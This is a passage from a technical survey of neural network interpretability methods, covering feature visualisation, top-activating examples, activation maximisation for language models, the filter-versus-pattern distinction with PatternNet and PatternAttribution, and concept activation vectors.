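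The noise is a correct solution to the optimisation problem, since it activates the unit strongly. But researchers usually want to know which realistic input activates the unit most, so they add a regulariser, which steers the optimisation towards realistic images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers because earlier images had been hard to recognise.

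One kind of regulariser penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image after each step, which removes noise but also discourages real edges. Another kind randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image before each gradient calculation. An eye or a wheel still activates the unit when the image moves slightly, but a pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels does not. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

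A Fourier parameterisation changes what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine texture, and the search can adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write each step as

z ← z + η · ∇_z h(τ(F⁻¹(z)))

where z holds the strengths and positions of the waves, F⁻¹ turns them into pixels, τ is a random shift, rotation or resizing, and η is the step size. *Feature Visualization* also scales the waves so that broad ones change faster than fine ones. Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose the gradient is 3 for one and −1 for the other. An ordinary step changes their average by 1 and moves each of them 2 away from it. If changes to the average count four times as much, the pixels change by 6 and 2 instead, so both get brighter. The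 activation still rises, but the image stays smoother.

This rescaling changes which peak the search tends to reach, but not which images are peaks. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Zhu and Cangelosi applied their version to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the ladybird class, all four gave red and black spotted patterns, though the transformer's images were more diffuse. They judged the results by eye, which is evidence only of plausibility.

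The strongest regularisers are generative models, which have learned from real data what images look like. The search adjusts the generator's input, and the generator produces the image. *Feature Visualization* found that this method gives the most photorealistic results, but warned that it can be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with language models. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, completes a short description, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes a picture from it. The classifier scores the picture. The gradient of that score passes back through the whole chain and is used to adjust a set of vectors at the start of BERT's input, which changes the words BERT fills in. Another model captions 50 of the resulting pictures and writes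 a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested what the search added by comparing its optimised prompts with the plain class name on 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 images for each. In 15 classes, the features under study belonged to the object itself, and the optimised prompts scored 87.9 against 86.4 for the class name. In the other 15, the features were incidental, such as a background, and the optimised prompts scored 63.0 against 43.1. The search is therefore most useful where the network relies on something the class name doesn't mention, although the scores varied widely between classes.

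They also started some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and the method still recovered features of the right class. This suggests that the starting word doesn't determine the result, but it is weaker evidence about the details that Stable Diffusion adds to any picture of a tiger.

Even a realistic image shows only one of the inputs that may strongly activate a unit. In *Feature Visualization*, optimising a single image for one unit produced the top of a dog's head with both eyes, which suggested that the unit detects heads. *Feature Visualization* then optimised several images at once, with a penalty for resembling each other. Some of these images had no eyes, but they all showed fur, which suggested that the unit detects dog fur. The same procedure showed that another unit responds to cats, foxes and cars. Because the penalty can also add irrelevant details,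 including eyes, the article checked its conclusions against real photographs.

### Top-activating examples and the interpretability illusion

The main alternative is to run a dataset through the network and collect the inputs that activate a unit most. These examples are realistic because they come from the dataset, which also contains inputs that activate the unit weakly or moderately. Erhan and colleagues saw no clear way to decide how many examples to keep, how to combine them, or which part of each one mattered. *Feature Visualization* adds that examples can't show whether a feature activates the unit or only tends to appear alongside one that does.

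What a neuron appears to respond to can also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each dataset would have supported a confident label, but the label would have differed between datasets. The top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or a case.

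To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether the ten were top-activating or random. Some of the top-activating groups came from random directions, which are random weighted combinations of neurons:

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern |
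|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The experiment also included random directions. If these yield patterns as often as neurons do, finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role.

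Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error but mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a direction in one region therefore needn't resemble those in another.

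Some of the conflicting labels may come from comparing strong activations with weak ones, which would partly defend the method. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. This difference would make the problem easier to detect, but a researcher with a single dataset could not see it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, and they found evidence that some directions keep their meaning across them.

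Labels may also conflict because a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to split a neuron's top-activating texts into separate meanings, describe each one, and revise each description according to how well it predicts activations on new text. It found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in one layer of Llama 3.1. The main comparison was with the same system without revision, so it shows that revision helps but not that the number of meanings is right.

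A description can also be tested by generating new inputs from it. Lad, Franke and colleagues (*Letting the Neural Code Speak*, 2026) did this for neurons in V1 and V4, two visual areas of the macaque brain. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict the neurons' responses. For each neuron, a language model described what the 15 most activating and 15 least activating of 1.2 million photographs had in common, and an image generator drew new pictures from the descriptions. For 96% of V4 neurons, these pictures produced a response above the 95th percentile for natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs.

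Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked equally well in V4 but for only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because the simple features that V1 detects are hard to put into words. The responses were the twin's predictions rather than new recordings from a brain. Even so, the descriptions could have failed this test, unlike a label simply attached to a set of examples.

### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent needs inputs that can change by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. Tokens are discrete, so a search can instead adjust each token's embedding, the numbers that represent it. The result usually matches no real token, and *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that replacing it with the nearest one can leave the activation low.

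Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on adversarial prompts, swaps whole tokens instead. It uses the gradient to estimate how much placing each vocabulary token at each position would raise the activation. It then tries a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best, and repeats. The estimate is often wrong, as the toy network's gradient was, because it extends a local slope across a large jump.

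The prompts that GCG finds are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, or EPO, to maximise

L(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

where f(t) is the activation for a prompt t of n tokens, and p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, unlikely text lowers the total. No single value of λ suits every unit, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, and picks the best variant for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape from poor solutions. The result is a range of prompts, from fluent ones with moderate activations to garbled ones with high activations.

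Thompson and colleagues used EPO to study a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and the combination "i.e. for example", which activated the neuron more than either phrase alone. Only a very large dataset would have contained these examples. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 random starts, so a single run could easily have missed the pattern. The neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts at activations below about 5, which can't be seen from the maximum alone.

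*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such methods. One set of tasks requires, for each of 205 sparse autoencoder features (learned combinations of units), fluent text that strongly activates the feature. The benchmark measures activation relative to the top example in a large text corpus, and fluency by the average −log p per token. Only outputs with an average between 3 and 9 count, because lower values often mean repetition and higher ones mean gibberish. The fluency measure agreed closely with people's ratings on a sample of texts.

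EPO beat the top corpus example on 95% of the features and beat prompts written by GPT-4o on 97%. Graham and colleagues improved it by having another model rewrite the tokens that contributed least, and this version beat plain EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%. The searches also corrected some labels. For example, one feature with a misleading published description turned out to respond mostly to the number "1".

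A second set of tasks involves changing one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word at the end. In one story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the goal was to make "rash" more likely than "sound". EPO met this target with a nearly meaningless sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely as a skin condition but did not provide the kind of context the task was meant to elicit.

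Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, questioned whether fluency matters when the aim is to understand a feature. They tested methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B and counted all outputs, fluent or not. GCG beat EPO on 63% of features, whereas EPO had beaten GCG on 92% in ContextBench. The reversal comes partly from the different rules on fluency and may also come partly from the set-up. Cardoso and colleagues took the best of six independent GCG searches, while EPO's prompts tend to become variants of each other. Their own method, which builds several groups of prompts and then improves each group separately, beat GCG on 70% of features.

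Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 features on how clearly they showed the feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference, but prompts with higher activations tended to score higher. The raters had already seen a description of each feature and its top examples, so the scores show whether people could recognise a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

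### How the network processes the images

A network might respond strongly to an optimised image but process it differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They visualised units in its last layer because each represents a known class. If the image for the cat unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

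The researchers made 10 images for each of 10 randomly selected classes, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified. To compare two images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the images' activations across a whole layer. The correlation is 1 if the activations rank in the same order for both images, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They used a sample of pairs because the largest layer has 802,816 activations, and they estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years.

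The raw correlations are hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore scaled them for each layer:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If r_same is 0.30, r_diff is 0.20 and r_vis is 0.22, the similarity is 0.2, because r_vis is a fifth of the way from r_diff to r_same.

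The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of other classes did. It rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accepted that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in low-level features, but expected agreement in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts.

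The result is good evidence against one common use of these images. If the visualisation of a class contains an ear, the units that respond to that ear may not be the ones that respond to photographs of the class. The rise in the last layers doesn't show that they are the same units, because the search was designed to activate a last-layer unit, and different routes through the network can produce similar activations near the end.

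But the unit does respond to the image, usually more strongly than to any photograph, so a low similarity doesn't mean that the visualisation misrepresents the unit's selectivity. The test also doesn't measure whether people can use the images to predict how a unit will respond, which requires experiments with people.

The correlation also gives every activation in a layer the same weight. Photographs of cats may have sofas and carpets in common, and a visualisation without these backgrounds would score lower even if it activated every unit that matters for recognising a cat. Weighting each unit by its effect on the class score would address this problem more directly.

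The scaled figures are least informative in the earliest layers. Units there respond to edges and colours, which depend little on the class, so r_same and r_diff can be almost equal. A small error in either can then change the result a lot. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the two differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers. The low values in the middle of the network are stronger evidence.

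The test covered one network, ten of its last-layer units and one way of making images. Images from a generative model would probably score higher because they look more like photographs, but the higher score could reflect what the generator learned about cats instead of what the classifier learned. Geirhos and colleagues present the test as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is reliable.

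Geirhos et al. (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. An outside auditor who did not train the network therefore can't treat its visualisations as reliable evidence of what it does. The paper also proves theorems about how little a function's maximum reveals about the rest of the function. It recommends using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples.

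## Linear models, signal patterns and PatternNet

For a single linear unit, most attribution methods return either the weights or the weights multiplied by the input. The gradient, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation all return the weights, because they differ in how they treat ReLUs and a linear unit has none. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that weights can be a bad guide to where a signal is in the data. Kindermans and colleagues applied this argument to neural networks. They reasoned that if a method fails on a linear model, the simplest neural network, its use in a network with millions of weights is a cause for concern.

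### The filter and the pattern

Suppose a unit has two inputs and must recover a number y from them. The first input contains y plus interference of strength ε, and the second contains only the interference:

x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1)

Here y · (1, 0) is the signal, and its direction, (1, 0), is the pattern. The rest, ε · (1, 1), is the distractor. With the weights w = (1, −1), the unit computes x₁ − x₂, which equals y. This weight vector is called the filter because it removes the distractor.

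The two weights are equally large, although x₂ contains no information about y. In Haufe and colleagues' version of this example, the inputs are two channels of a brain recording and the interference might be a heartbeat. Anyone who read the weights as a map would place the brain activity in a channel that doesn't record it. A surgeon who used that map could cut the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that needed surgery.

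Two conditions determine the filter. Its product with the signal direction must be 1, so that the output equals y, and its product with the distractor direction must be 0. If the distractor rotates, the filter has to rotate as well, but the pattern stays where it is:

| Distractor direction | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
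| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The filter and the pattern agree only in the last row, where the distractor is perpendicular to the signal.

The pattern can also change while the filter stays the same. If the signal direction becomes (2, 1) and the distractor stays at (1, 1), then x₁ − x₂ still equals y, so the filter is still (1, −1). The weights alone therefore do not determine the pattern.

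Real data contain many distractors as well as random noise. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) writes the input as one signal plus any number of distractors, all of which the filter must cancel. No choice of weights can cancel noise that is equally strong in every direction, so the best filter for such noise is the shortest one that still recovers y. Without distractors, that filter points along the pattern. A trained filter is usually a compromise between cancelling the distractors and staying short.

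### Three explanations of one output

When y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. Kindermans and colleagues compare explanation methods by their estimates of the signal. Multiplying each input's estimated signal by its weight gives that input's attribution.

| Assumption about the signal | Estimated signal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input is signal | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) |
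| The signal lies along the filter | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| The signal lies along the pattern | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The first row is gradient times input, which is equivalent here to LRP's basic z rule. The distractor contributes 2 of the first input's score of 2.5 and all of the second input's score of −2. These contributions cancel when the unit adds its inputs, but both remain in a map that scores each input separately. Kindermans and colleagues say this is why z-rule heat maps look noisy.

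The second row corresponds to the assumption behind DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation, with the weights scaled so that the estimated signal reproduces the output. The distractor's large values are gone, but half of the output is still attributed to x₂. Only the third row recovers the true signal.

All three attributions add up to 0.5, so their totals can't be used to choose between them. Giving x₂ nothing is also questionable, because setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 0.5 to 2.5. The unit uses x₂ only to remove interference, which makes x₂ a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that, for a similar two-input classifier, the best possible weights include the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated, while the pattern gives it exactly zero. Researchers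 disagree about whether crediting a suppressor is an error. The answer depends on whether the attribution is meant to show what the unit computes or where its output is visible in the data.

### Computing the pattern

Let the estimated signal be a · y, where a is the unknown pattern. Whatever remains of the input, x − a · y, should have no covariance with y. This gives

cov[x, y] − a · var(y) = 0, so a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

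In the example, suppose y and ε are independent with mean zero, y has variance 1, and ε has variance 4. Then x₁ has covariance 1 with y and x₂ has covariance 0, so a = (1, 0).

The same result follows from the filter. Because y = w · x, the covariance of x with y is Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Here Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by w = (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variances, Σw would point in the same direction as w, and the weights could be interpreted directly. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

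For a model with several outputs, they prove the general formula

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

where the columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are the patterns and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. These are the only patterns for which the leftover noise is uncorrelated with every output.

In one of their examples, two classes differ in their average value of x₁ but not of x₂, and the noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so it gives twice as much weight to x₂, the input that carries no information about the class. The classifier's pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

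Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The researchers trained classifiers and measured how closely each filter matched the true signal pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for an ordinary filter, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights and 0.76 with a penalty on large weights. The patterns they calculated from these filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights were consistent enough that they would have passed a significance test.

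The correct answer is not known for real brain recordings, so Haufe and colleagues used physics to check their results. They extracted five rhythms from the scalp recording of a person at rest. A single electrical source in the brain could account for each of the five patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but it accounted for the filters much less well, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56.

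For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the formula makes the pattern proportional to the covariance of each input with the target. Calculating this covariance requires only the data, so the pattern adds no information about the model.

Neuroscientists still use the formula routinely. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings. It keeps only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the researchers labelled the classes.

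### Scoring a guess at the signal

The true signal for a hidden unit in a trained network is unknown, so an estimate S(x) can't be compared with it. The estimate should at least reproduce the unit's output, so that w · S(x) = y, but infinitely many estimates do that. In the worked example, the true signal is (0.5, 0), but (1.5, 1) has the same dot product with the weights (1, −1), which is 0.5.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore look at what the estimate leaves behind. If the signal is really gone from the residual x − S(x), no weighted sum of the residual should correlate with the output. Their quality measure is

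ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr( w · x, v · (x − S(x)) )

where v can be any vector of weights. With the same variances as before, the pattern scores 1 and the filter scores 0.76. The estimate that produced (1.5, 1), which takes (3, 2) as the signal direction, scores 0.29.

Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, found a loophole. Take an estimator that returns the true signal plus five times the distractor, which in the example is (10.5, 10). It reproduces the output, and its residual is only distractor, so ρ is a perfect 1. They proposed adding a term for how well a weighted sum of the estimated signal can predict the output:

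ρ′(S) = max over v₁ of corr( w · x, v₁ · S(x) ) − max over v₂ of corr( w · x, v₂ · (x − S(x)) )

This does not close the loophole, because the filter w is itself a possible choice of v₁, and w · S(x) equals the output for every estimator that meets the first requirement. For these estimators, the new term is always 1 and ρ′ equals ρ. Restricting the estimator works better. If the estimated signal has to be a fixed direction multiplied by y, it can't include a distractor that varies independently of y, and the pattern is the only estimate that scores 1.

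### Units with a ReLU

A ReLU sets a unit's negative outputs to zero, so the unit's weights only need to cancel distractors in inputs that activate it. The signal can also take a different form when the unit is inactive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore use two patterns, a₊ for inputs with y > 0 and a₋ for the rest.

To derive them, they split the covariance of x and y into one part from each group of inputs and require the estimated signal to match each part separately. If E₊ is the average over inputs with y > 0 and E is the average over all inputs, then

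a₊ = ( E₊[xy] − E₊[x] · E[y] ) / ( E₊[y²] − E₊[y] · E[y] )

The formula for a₋ is the same with averages over the other group.

A unit with weights (1, −1) compares two pixels. In half the images the first pixel is brighter by 1, so x = (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1) and y = 1. In the other half the second pixel is brighter by 1, so x = (0, 1) + ε · (1, 1) and y = −1. If ε averages zero, the single linear pattern is (0.5, −0.5), which matches neither case. The two-component estimator gives a₊ = (1, 0) and a₋ = (0, −1), and multiplying each by its y yields the correct signal.

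When the relation between input and output is linear, this estimator reduces to the linear one only if the distractor averages zero. Kindermans and colleagues say that linearity is enough, and that the estimator therefore also solves the original example. But if ε averages 1 and y is 1 or −1 equally often, the average input when y = 1 is (2, 1), and the estimator gives a₊ = (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). The linear formula is unaffected, because a covariance does not depend on the averages of its variables. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the distractor is unlikely to average zero inside a network, and a₊ can then mix the pattern with the typical input that activates the unit.

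### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Both methods keep the backward pass of the ordinary gradient, including the mask mⱼ that blocks inactive units, but replace the weights wᵢⱼ. If aᵢⱼ is the entry for input i in the a₊ of unit j, the rules are

PatternNet: gᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · mⱼ · gⱼ

PatternAttribution: gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · aᵢⱼ · mⱼ · gⱼ

The starting value is the activation to be explained. PatternNet returns an estimated signal, and PatternAttribution returns contributions. In the worked example, both happen to give (0.5, 0). Neither method attributes anything to the bias, because a constant has no covariance with the output.

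Kindermans and colleagues present PatternAttribution as a version of deep Taylor decomposition that uses the estimated distractor as each unit's zero point. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, implements it by multiplying PatternNet's stored patterns by the weights and changing nothing else. Once the patterns are computed, each explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

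### Experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet photographs. They fitted the patterns on the first half of the training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors. They used the second half to find the best v for every unit, which the quality measure requires. They then calculated ρ on 50,000 validation images that neither step had used.

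Estimators that assume a random signal direction removed almost none of the correlation. Weight directions removed some in the first layer, so the filters there are at least similar to the patterns. In higher layers, weight directions did little better than random ones. The learned patterns removed much more throughout the network. The linear and two-component estimators were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers at the end.

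This is strong evidence against the implicit assumption in DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation that weights in a deep network point along the signal. It is weaker evidence for the patterns, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by maximising ρ. The linear pattern leaves no correlation on the images used for fitting, so the considerable correlation it left in the fully connected layers is puzzling. Kindermans and colleagues attributed this correlation to the ReLU, but some of it may have arisen because the patterns didn't carry over precisely to new images.

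Their second experiment tested whole heat maps. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, added up the attributions within each patch, and ranked the patches by total. Starting with the highest-ranked, they replaced each patch with its average colour, up to 100 patches, or about 16% of the image. If the ranking is good, the network's confidence in its original answer should fall quickly.

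The two-component estimator did best by a large margin. The filter-based estimator and gradient times input both did better than the linear pattern, and a random order did worst, as expected.

The poor result for the linear pattern is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which it easily beat the filter. A high ρ for individual units evidently doesn't guarantee a good heat map for the network. It is also unclear why the two pattern estimators differ so much when their scores were similar in most layers. The difference could come from the fully connected layers, or from something that ρ doesn't measure, such as the average input that a₊ can include.

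The large margin also depended on which methods were compared, since the experiment included only signal estimators. In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) repeated the test on VGG-16 with a wider range of methods. PatternAttribution again beat gradient times input, but it performed about as well as Guided Backpropagation, which fails on the worked example. Either that theoretical fault matters little here, or the test isn't sensitive to it.

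### From one unit to a network

Kindermans and colleagues describe their methods as theoretically sound for linear models. The claim holds for a single linear unit but not for two linear layers in a row, because the methods estimate each unit's pattern separately and then add the results. In the 2016 paper, they had called the independence of units a simplifying assumption.

The toy network from earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 1), illustrates the problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ vary slightly and independently around (4, 2), with equal variance. Both hidden units then stay active, and the cat score, h₁ − h₂, is 2x₁ + x₂ − 3. If we treat the score as one linear unit, its pattern is (0.4, 0.2).

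PatternNet instead goes through the hidden layer, where the pattern of h₁ is (0.1, 0.3) and the pattern of h₂ is (−0.2, 0.4). In the top layer, h₂ has no covariance with the cat score, so the pattern there is (1, 0) and only h₁ contributes to the result. That result is (0.1, 0.3), which reverses the ranking of the two inputs. For the same reason, PatternAttribution gives x₁ 10% of the credit and x₂ 90%, whereas the single-unit calculation gives 80% and 20%.

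The error comes from the correlation between h₁ and h₂. The general formula of Haufe and colleagues corrects for it through the factor Σₛ⁻¹, and applying it to the hidden layer does give (0.4, 0.2). But the formula requires inverting a covariance matrix for each layer, while PatternNet only needs averages for each unit.

The theory also assumes that each signal is a fixed direction multiplied by the output. Two directions are more flexible than one, but a unit that responds to both cats and cars still gets a single a₊, which averages over everything that activates it. Haufe and colleagues expected that filters could be converted exactly to patterns for nonlinear models only in very special cases.

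Patterns also depend on the data as much as on the network. The same network can have different patterns when it is applied to a different kind of image, even though its weights haven't changed. Because of correlations in the data, a pattern can even include inputs that the network ignores. If the worked example had a third input that always equalled y and had a weight of zero, its entry in the pattern would be 1. PatternNet would then display it as part of the signal even though it has no effect on the unit's output. PatternAttribution avoids this mistake because it multiplies the pattern by the weight.

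A small flaw in the filter can also distort the pattern. If training had stopped at the weights (1, −0.9), the filter would let through a tenth of the distractor. With the variances used before, the pattern's entry for x₂ would then rise from 0 to 0.38. Haufe and colleagues warn of this effect and advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its patterns.

In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues tested a simpler pattern rule on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer. The heat maps gave more relevance to the black areas beside a digit than to the digit itself. This looked odd but might have been correct, since filling the gap at the top of a 4 would turn it into a 9. They had no known answer to check the maps against, and said that benchmarks with one were necessary. Other researchers have since found that PatternAttribution's heat maps are insensitive to the network's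 later layers.

### Later extensions

Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to a convolutional network that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. The method highlighted pairs of words with a clear sentiment and largely ignored uninformative ones. They judged the results by reading the highlighted words, which gives evidence that the explanations are plausible. Other researchers have used patterns to define directions for human concepts inside a network.

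Schwarzenberg and Castle addressed a different failure. PatternAttribution still uses the ReLU's mask, so it gives zero wherever the output has levelled off. They combined the worked example with a function that stops rising:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ − x₂))

With y = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the input is (2, 0.5) and the output is 1. The ReLU is inactive, so PatternAttribution gives (0, 0). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives about (1.33, −0.33), which attributes the output to both the signal and the distractor in x₂. Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients uses the PatternAttribution backward pass at each step along the line from the baseline to the input and gives (1.33, 0).

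The remaining figure is still too high, because the method multiplies by the whole of x₁, including the 0.5 from the distractor. As a result, the contributions no longer add up to the change in the output. In the test on VGG-16, the new method did better than all nine others. Schwarzenberg and Castle caution that several of the other methods have settings that could affect their results, and that researchers dispute the test.

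Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, avoid working through the layers. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the network near one input. It can get this from LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. PatternLocal then computes the pattern of the approximation from training examples, giving more weight to those near the input:

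a = cov[x, ỹ] / ( var(ỹ) + λ )

where ỹ is the output of the approximation and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. They use ỹ and not the correct label because the label would explain the task instead of the model.

Their main example has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so it uses x₃ only to remove d. When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), while PatternLocal's result is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

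Gjølbye and colleagues claim that x₃ gets zero for any weighting that depends only on distance from the input, but their proof uses the covariances of the unweighted data, which a narrow weighting changes. As the weighting narrows, the nearby examples spread out almost equally in every direction, and the pattern approaches the gradient. If s₁, s₂ and d are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the weighting is a bell curve with the same variance, the pattern is proportional to (7, 11, 2). This is still much better than the gradient for x₃, but a narrower weighting, which describes the region near the input more accurately, removes less of the distractor.

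Gjølbye and colleagues report that, on artificial images with planted shapes, PatternLocal clearly beat other attribution methods in the nonlinear tasks, although simple edge detectors matched or beat it in one of them. PatternLocal needs enough training examples near the input, and a given position must correspond to roughly the same thing in each example. The second requirement is reasonable for brain scans taken from a standard angle, but not for ordinary photographs, in which the same object can appear anywhere.

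## Directions that stand for concepts

A network may represent a concept such as "striped" with a weighted combination of a layer's units rather than a single unit. Such a combination is a direction in the layer's activation space. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called this direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and proposed a test of whether a network's answers depend on it.

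### From examples to a score

A user defines the concept by collecting examples of it, such as photographs of striped objects, along with a set of random photographs. A few dozen examples can be enough, and Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept in one case. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to distinguish their activations in a chosen layer. The CAV, v, is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the side with the concept.

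The test, called TCAV, measures how a class score responds to a small step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) denotes the layer's activations on image x, and h is the function that maps them through the later layers to the class's logit. Like a saliency map, S(x) measures sensitivity, but to a concept instead of a pixel. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8.

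The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages S(x) itself.

Even a random set of images produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore fitted each CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. To distinguish related concepts, they also fitted relative CAVs, which, for example, compare striped images with dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones.

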